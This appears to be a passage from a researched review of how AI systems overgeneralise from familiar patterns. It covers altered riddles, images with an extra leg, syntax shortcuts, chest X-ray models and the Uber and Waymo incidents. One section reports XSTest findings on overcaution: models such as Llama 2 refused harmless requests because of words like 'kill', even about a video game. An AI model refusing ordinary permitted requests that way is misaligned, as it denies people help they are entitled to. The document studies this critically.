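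The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Averaged over both types, the two groups scored almost the same, 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so the overall average alone would have hidden the difference. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick that the question no longer contained.

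All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and an overall accuracy of 91%, a considerable improvement on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the largest drops. The failure persists in other models. Claude Opus 4.6 also had one of the largest drops, and every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro gave inventive answers to more than a third of the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation and did not use "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Their results therefore do not show how the same models would do if they could reason at greater length.

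*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar weakness in logic puzzles. Its 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles change details so that the usual solution no longer works. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

The same kind of error can occur in medical ethics. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, published in July 2025 by researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York and Rabin Medical Center in Israel, describes how models responded to altered versions of familiar cases. In an old puzzle, a surgeon refuses to operate on an injured boy because he is the surgeon's son, and people often fail to realise that the surgeon is his mother. When the researchers rewrote the story to state that the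 surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. In another classic case, parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. When the rewritten version stated that the parents had consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai's announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often models make this error.

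### Memory, careless reading or a bad question

A model may answer an altered puzzle wrongly because it has reproduced a memorised solution. It may also have overlooked the changed detail, as a hurried person might, without having memorised the original. Or the question may be ambiguous, in which case the "wrong" answer could be reasonable.

To test for memory, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no link) and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly (0.76). A general tendency to make mistakes would tend to lower both scores, so this is good evidence that memory contributes to the errors. However, it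 is still a correlation, and the most famous riddles may also have the most misleading altered versions for other reasons.

The effect of careless reading is harder to isolate. If it were the main cause of the errors, models that work through a problem in steps should do much better. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o3, which works in steps. GPT-4o missed 48 variants that o3 solved, and o3 missed 3 that GPT-4o solved. But these are different models, so the steps may not explain the whole gap. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers gave the same five small open models different instructions. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points when the instructions included avoiding outside knowledge and unstated assumptions. InternLM had the largest rise, from 26.8% to 36.9%. Closer attention to the text therefore seems to help, but these models still got many of the variants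 wrong.

Ambiguity is a problem in this kind of test. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur or using the bridge. The usual explanation, that the river is frozen, does not fit a hot day, but an open question allows many others. The researchers rewrote it to ask whether the river was more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. They restricted 43 open questions in this way, and reworded puzzles when a model gave an unintended but valid answer.

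Fascendini and colleagues scored every answer twice, once accepting only the intended solution and once accepting any logically valid one. Accepting any valid solution raised people's accuracy from 36.7% to 50.5% on genuine riddles, but only from 77.4% to 80.5% on altered ones. The contrast between people and models held under both scoring methods, so ambiguity cannot explain it.

Another objection is that expecting a trick is sensible, because most texts that look like riddles are riddles. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be a rational inference from the training data, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. People in the study faced the same misleading form, but gave inventive answers to only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

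### Pictures that break a common regularity

A picture of a dog with five legs can test whether a model counts the legs shown or relies on its knowledge that dogs have four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to 91 kinds of animal, then checked the results by hand. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) how many legs each animal had, using wording that did not suggest the usual number. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models on this task and six others.

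| Subject | Change to the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | A familiar part altered, such as a fourth stripe added to three | 6.1% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Invented grids of dots or tally marks | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
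| Optical illusions | Half the images altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9% |

About three quarters of all answers matched what common knowledge or the pattern in the image would suggest. The models scored 50.9% on illusions, which is no better than guessing between "yes" and "no" and about what a model would score by always giving the textbook answer. On the altered illusions alone, they scored 23.7%.

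All five models were 100% correct on unaltered images. Vo and colleagues use this result to show that the models recognised the subjects and had learned the usual numbers. It does not show that they could count, since a model that only recalled "a dog has four legs" would also score 100%.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers. It recognised the leg count with 95.3% accuracy, so the information was present at that stage and the error probably arises later. This result must come from models other than the five main ones, whose makers don't offer the access to internals that probing requires. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that knowledge associated with the name influences the answer.

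Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of biased answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. This fits the explanation that familiar surroundings trigger the familiar answer, though removing the background may also have made the relevant parts easier to find. Models specifically trained to count did better than the five main models but still averaged only 36.0%, so some of the difficulty lies in counting itself.

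The invented grids show that the effect does not require a memorised fact. Vo and colleagues created the patterns, so no model could have learned them from the internet, yet 56% of the wrong counts matched the count expected from the surrounding cells. The models had apparently picked up a regularity within the image and applied it to the one cell that broke it.

Asking the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference, and showing them examples of altered images did not help. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models produced more text before answering, then declined as the text grew longer still. When o4-mini could use tools to crop or enlarge the image, its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used the tools for fewer than a third of the questions.

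Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok 4, two later models from 2025. These results may not hold for models from 2026, especially any that use image tools more often.

### Sentence structure tied to a subject

A model can also use grammar as a shortcut. If most questions in the training data with the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, the model may associate that pattern with geography. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has much the same pattern.

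To test the idea in a controlled setting, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples. Each example linked a pair of names, such as a city and its country or a book and its author. Every type of relation had its own sentence structure, but all the structures meant roughly the same neutral thing, that one name is associated with the other. A model that relied on meaning should therefore do equally well when a city and its country appear in the sentence structure used for musical or literary genres.

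The largest model, with 13 billion adjustable weights, did much worse. The table gives the share of pairs it completed correctly.

| Wording of the prompt | Structure from the same subject | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same grammatical pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

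The smaller models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, showed the same large drop when the structure came from another subject. The model completed the pair just as often with antonyms as with synonyms, even though antonyms change the meaning of the sentence, so it made little use of what the sentence stated about the two names.

However, at least in this model, the subject seems to have become linked to a familiar style of wording, of which grammar is only one part. Random words in the correct grammatical pattern reduced accuracy to 0.13, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of this experiment. Paraphrases, which change the structure, reduced accuracy only to 0.84.

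Shaib and colleagues designed their prompts partly to distinguish this kind of link from memorisation. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would answer correctly in every kind of sentence, while one that had memorised whole prompts would succeed only with the exact training wording. The OLMo-2 results fit neither pattern.

The evidence for finished commercial models is weaker. The researchers combined short texts, such as tweets to label as positive, negative or neutral, with a range of instructions. They counted an instruction as familiar for a tweet if the model labelled that tweet correctly under it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. After they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 with familiar instructions and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones.

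Part of this gap follows from how the examples were sorted. A model that mislabels a sarcastic tweet will probably mislabel it again after a small change to the instruction, whether or not sentence structure contributed to the first mistake. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both groups on the same test. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these instructions. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, so the study gives no direct evidence about most of the leading models of 2026.

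### Harmless requests that contain an alarming word

Training language models to refuse dangerous requests can also lead to overgeneralisation. A model may learn to associate the word "kill" with refusal and then refuse to help somebody kill weeds. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, including where to buy a can of coke and how best to gut a fish. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. Many of these differ from a harmless question by only a few words, as "kill a person" differs from "kill a Python process" (stop a running computer program).

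The researchers read and classified every answer by hand. A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering. The table shows the results for the harmless questions.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original standing instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, without safety instructions | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
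| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Mistral 7B had a low refusal rate, but without safety instructions it complied with even the most unsafe questions. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. Most of its mistaken refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistaken refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to particular words. This is overgeneralisation rather than overfitting in the usual sense, since the models were not fitting noise. Some of the answers suggest another cause. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 replied that it could not help with killing, whether in a game or in real life. The answer mentions the game, so the model had registered the harmless context but still applied a rule about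 violence too broadly.

Llama 2's standing instructions also contributed to its refusals. Removing them, without any retraining, halved the total share of full and partial refusals, so what the model had learned about individual words was not the only cause. Meta, which makes Llama, dropped those instructions after this and other criticism.

A few disputed cases may come from the questions themselves. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on automated safety judges, attributes disagreements over XSTest partly to judges that react to keywords and partly to ambiguous questions, for instance about whether a fact is public or private. This explanation is an expectation based on XSTest's design, and the paper doesn't measure how much each cause contributes. The refusal rates date from 2023 and can't serve as estimates for current models.

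### Wrong answers that look certain

Users could discard answers based on misleading associations if the model gave some sign of doubt whenever it relied on one. Researchers have developed several methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Some methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. Others ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Still others train a probe, a small classifier that checks the network's internal activity for signs of falsehood.

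*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether these methods still work when the error comes from a spurious correlation. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of some of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random, so a higher ρ meant a stronger link between surnames and attributes.

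A simple calculation shows what this does to a model's confidence. Suppose that there are 100 possible birth cities and that the model has to answer for a person it knows nothing about. The chance that this person was born in the city linked to the surname is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/100

With ρ = 0, every city has a probability of 1%, and a well-calibrated model would show its uncertainty. With ρ = 0.9, the linked city has a probability of about 90%. The model would assign that city a high probability and name it about nine times in ten, even though it has no more information about this particular person than before. For the one person in ten born elsewhere, the answer would usually be wrong and look just as certain.

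The results matched this reasoning. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most no longer worked reasonably well. Both probes of internal activity and methods based on word probabilities were affected. The same happened when the researchers taught SmolLM2, an existing language model with 1.7 billion weights, about the invented people.

Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused fewer questions about people they had not seen and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with 1 billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Both sizes are small by commercial standards, so the comparison does not show whether much larger models would be more robust.

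Wang and colleagues tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't control the correlations in the training data, so they estimated them from Wikipedia. They measured overlap as the number of articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer, divided by the number that mention at least one of them. If 40 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.33.

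As the overlap increased, the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, rated their own confidence higher and answered more consistently over ten attempts. On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the researchers could also test detectors that need access to the model's probabilities and internal activity. All these detectors got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

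This part of the study is less conclusive than the experiment with invented people. Overlap in Wikipedia is only a proxy for a spurious correlation, because two names can often appear together for good reasons. Questions with high overlap may also differ from the others in ways that make errors harder to detect. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise in a simple mathematical model. In one region of the possible inputs, the label is +1 in 99% of cases and −1 in the rest, so its average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Under their assumptions, a method that generalises well from enough data gives an output close to 0.98 throughout this region, even for inputs it has never seen. A detector that flags only outputs below some lower threshold will therefore accept the rare wrong answers too. A method that only memorised its training examples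 would be easy to check, because it would give no confident answer for any new input, but it could not generalise. As with Bishop's reject option, finding the remaining errors requires information from outside the model, such as a record of where each person was born.

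## Failures of deployed systems in medicine, face recognition, driving and security

Researchers set up the failures described in the last two sections. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from audits and incident reports. The hospital audits don't fully count as evidence about deployed systems, because the researchers trained the models themselves, following published designs, and no doctor was relying on them.

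### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

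| Source of training images | New images from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of these five drops were statistically significant. The other two were the drops at Indiana for the two models trained on a single source. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

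The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined images, the highest of the three models, because it could tell the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of NIH's, so identifying the hospital helps predict pneumonia even without looking at the lungs. When tested on each hospital's images separately, the model scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, about the same as the models trained on one source.

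Zech and colleagues checked how informative. A rule that ignores the X-ray and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861. The published rates roughly reproduce this figure. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it. For a random pair, one image with pneumonia and one without:

- The first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH with probability 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74, and the rule ranks them correctly.
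- Both are from the same hospital with probability 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80 ≈ 0.25, and the rule has to guess.

That gives 0.74 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was a strong cue, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

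The problem remains even when a model is trained for a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

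This shows that the model could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether doing so caused the drop, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
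| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the model did as well in Indiana as at home. As the rates diverged, it looked better at home but not in Indiana. It is less certain that its performance in Indiana got worse, because 39 cases leave wide margins of error (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set, 0.552 to 0.730 for the last row).

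The experiment is convincing evidence of the shortcut but doesn't explain every drop in the first table. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling used a looser standard for positive cases. When a model trained on Mount Sinai data is tested on NIH data, or the reverse, the patients, scanners and labels therefore all change at once.

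### COVID-19 models and the markers on the film

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind to find out what they had learned. (The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).)

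In the usual training data, the 408 positive images, from 262 patients, came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, a serious flaw that no amount of further training could fix.

The models did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. Those models also did well on new images from the source they were trained on and badly on images from other sources.

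Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network often highlighted the left/right markers as well as the lungs. Heat maps are only suggestive, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most a handful had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-positive images, raised the odds about 700 times. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the cue matters but not how large its effect is on average.

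The researchers tested and rejected two other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same gap, so model size did not cause it. The gap also persisted when only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, so differing definitions of a case did not cause it either. They add that testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, if more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can gain accuracy by recognising sex.

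### What newer hospital audits find

Later audits still find that performance drops on unfamiliar data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs on four large X-ray collections. All of them did well on the collection they had trained on and significantly worse on the others. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, fell less than AUPRC, which depends on how many of the flagged images really show disease. AUPRC fell by as much as 0.411. Some of that drop may reflect rarer disease in the new collection, because AUPRC goes down when positive cases are scarce even if the model ranks patients equally well.

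A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers six studies that tested models on both internal and external data. All six models did worse on the external data, mostly by a small margin. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears. One model trained to find fractures in younger patients produced many more false alarms in older ones.

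A model can also fail on other patients from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer, and the AUC fell to 0.67.

Other results show the drop is avoidable. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on four sets of images, three of them from outside the training institution, with 15,097 patients in total. With one fixed threshold for all four sets, the model performed consistently but detected only 45% to 52% of the infected patients.

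How people assemble an image collection seems to affect whether it contains shortcuts. The 2023 study *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 image collections. In COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut.

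Models can still fail on new data when their training images are free of those two shortcuts. BIMCV, from Spain, and MIDRC, from the United States, were among the three clean collections, but *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) describes models trained on 510 BIMCV patients that performed no better than chance on 126 MIDRC images. The 2022 model scored 0.79 on images from MIDRC, so such images can be classified better than chance. Too little training data is a plausible explanation, but according to the JDCNet paper, its results don't identify the cause.

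### Faces: shortcuts, thin data and poor images

*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, lists errors on the faces of people of colour among the failures that often occur when a system is used in a context it was not trained for. The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018). They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

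Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same three companies' systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points since the first test. This rapid improvement shows that the original gap was not an unavoidable limit of the technology.

For its 2019 report on demographic effects, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on recognising who someone is, a different task from guessing their gender. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches (declaring two people to be the same) were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The ratios varied too much for any one of them to describe face recognition in general, and they don't show how products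 sold in 2026 perform.

A gap of this kind can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **A shortcut.** The system relies on something that accompanies identity or gender in the training set, such as hair length. Changing the hair while keeping the face the same would reveal it.
- **Thin training data.** The system has seen too few faces from a group to learn what distinguishes its members. Adding such faces should close the gap.
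- **Poor images.** The photograph does not contain the necessary detail. A better camera or better lighting should help, and more training images of the usual quality might not.

In NIST's audit, differences in false matches between demographic groups remained large even in high-quality photographs from official applications, so poor images can't be the main reason for them. Several algorithms developed in China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data play a part, but NIST did not have access to those data and could not test this directly. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depended more on image quality. Neither NIST's audit nor *Gender Shades* altered one cue at a time, so they don't establish what role shortcuts played.

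Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, describe a ten-year-old who could unlock his mother's iPhone with his own face when she had registered hers indoors at night, but not when she had registered it in different light. The phone and the two faces were the same, so the lighting made the difference, at least for this family. This small incident isolates the effect of the image better than either audit does.

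### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's records of what its sensors and software had done. The road was dry and the street lights were on, according to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

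The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the investigation. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time and can stop in roughly 23 metres of hard braking. The failure was in how the software handled the detection.

Uber's developers had not planned for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software never settled on "pedestrian" as a label for the woman and instead switched between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, explains that each switch also erased the record of where she had been. The software then treated her as a new object, with no past movement from which to predict her path.

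| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Sensors detect an object |
| Until 1.5 seconds | The label keeps changing, and the object's history is lost each time |
| 1.5 seconds | She is partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around an object it treats as stationary |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
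| 0.2 seconds | The car warns its operator that it is slowing down |

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 21 metres away, too close to stop, but hard braking could still have reduced the impact. It slowed only gradually because the developers had disabled emergency braking and steering, which had behaved erratically.

The human operator was meant to cover such gaps. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device, and that less than five months earlier Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause (NTSB abstract), but the car needed her to intervene because of the software's errors.

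Of the three ways in which a situation can exceed a system, this is an unfamiliar input. People often cross roads away from crossings, and they were unfamiliar to the system only because its design had left them out. The sequence of events is well established because the car logged it, but it is less clear how much of the failure was learned. The changing labels came from a trained classifier, while engineers chose to discard the history and ignore people away from crossings. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests that the failure was correctable, though the claim is the company's own.

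### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. From September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

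According to Waymo, the cars had recognised the bus and had stopped or were stopping. But the software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

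This is a very pure case of overgeneralisation. Getting out of a bus's way is usually right but is dangerous when the bus is letting children off. The bus and its flashing lights were cues for different actions. None of the three ways of exceeding a system fits this case perfectly, because the streets had not changed. The previous software had handled this familiar combination, but the update shifted the balance between two rules. Waymo's account of the cause is specific and comes from people with access to the code, but Waymo is an interested party.

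Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. But the incidents continued after the update, and one of them had a different cause.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus during that stop.

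The software had followed Bishop's reject option by referring an uncertain case to a person, who got it wrong. The report is preliminary and does not explain the assistant's answer or determine the probable cause. The video feed may have shown the signals poorly, which would make this a case of an unmeasured variable, or the assistant may have answered too hastily. Either way, the benefit of referring uncertain cases to a person depends on how accurately that person judges them.

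In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents are still under investigation.

Other Waymo incidents from the same winter look similar but may have little to do with recognition. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to the traffic lights being out. If so, the taxis probably faced a new combination of familiar cases, since dark traffic lights are ordinary individually but not across a whole district.

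On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo, its system detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If so, the system did not misclassify anything, and investigators have to ask whether 17 miles per hour was a suitable speed outside a school.

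### A crisp packet and a scratched cheek

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alarm over a 16-year-old sitting outside after football practice. The system, made by Omnilert, searches camera footage for weapons. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy, searched him and found an empty crisp packet.

According to news reports and the school's own account, staff in the district's security department looked at the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. The company maintained that the system had worked as intended, since its purpose is to show possible weapons to a human reviewer quickly. On that view, the false alarm was expected and the serious failure was in communication.

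The reason the software misclassified the packet as a gun can only be inferred. The boy told reporters that he was holding it with both hands and one finger out, so the software probably responded to a grip usually associated with a weapon. The training images may well have included no crumpled packets held that way, which would make the input unfamiliar. Confirming this would require testing the software on the same image with the packet or the hands altered.

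Chanda and Banerjee describe a very similar error in eastern China, where a traffic camera reported a driver for holding a phone when he was scratching his face. Here too, the position of the hand was typical of the offence but the object was missing. No one appears to have checked the photograph before the notice went out, and the authority cancelled the penalty after he complained. The consequences in Baltimore County were far more serious, for reasons that had little to do with the software. Staff had already cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, so armed officers searched the boy.

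### Errors of omission and commission

Chanda and Banerjee provide a way to sort such cases into errors of omission (failing to do something that should have been done) and errors of commission (doing something that should not have been done). They apply this distinction to a system's inputs, processing and outputs, and list 28 factors.

One of their examples of omission is a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing lorry but did not sound its horn, which a human driver would have done. The lorry driver had seen the shuttle but assumed it would keep a reasonable distance, and the lorry scraped it. The shuttle's attendant could not sound the horn because the operating company kept the manual controls locked in a storage compartment during rides.

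Chanda and Banerjee classify the traffic-camera case themselves. The table extends their list to the other incidents.

| Incident | Closest factor | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The design left out a situation that needed a decision | Omission, input |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | An update disrupted existing behaviour | Commission, processing |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The system and a person interacted badly | Commission, output |
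| Crisp packet | The training left out a rare variation of a familiar scene | Omission, input |
| Scratched cheek | The system missed important information in the image | Omission, input |

The scheme is useful for deciding what to repair. For example, an omission in the input calls for more data or another sensor, while a harmful update calls for better testing before release. The scheme is less reliable for explaining why a system failed. The Tempe crash also fits a factor under processing, because the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Chanda and Banerjee consider processing errors only after ruling out input errors, so the order of checking partly determines the classification. They acknowledge that their categories overlap and that one failure can have several causes.

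### Missing denominators and mixed causes

Failure rates can't be calculated from incident reports alone, because the reports don't include how many times the system could have failed. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The failure rate would be about 1.2% if the cars had met 2,000 stopped school buses by then, or about 0.1% if they had met 20,000. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and do better than human drivers. That figure doesn't separate Austin from other cities, or buses with flashing lights from moving buses.

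The figure for human drivers has the same gap. School Transportation News reports that drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000. Waymo's count of 23 is far smaller mainly because it has far fewer cars.

The number of recorded failures depends on how closely the cars are monitored. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so it records Waymo cars illegally passing them in cases that a city without such cameras would miss. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it knew of one incident in Atlanta but judged earlier ones very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

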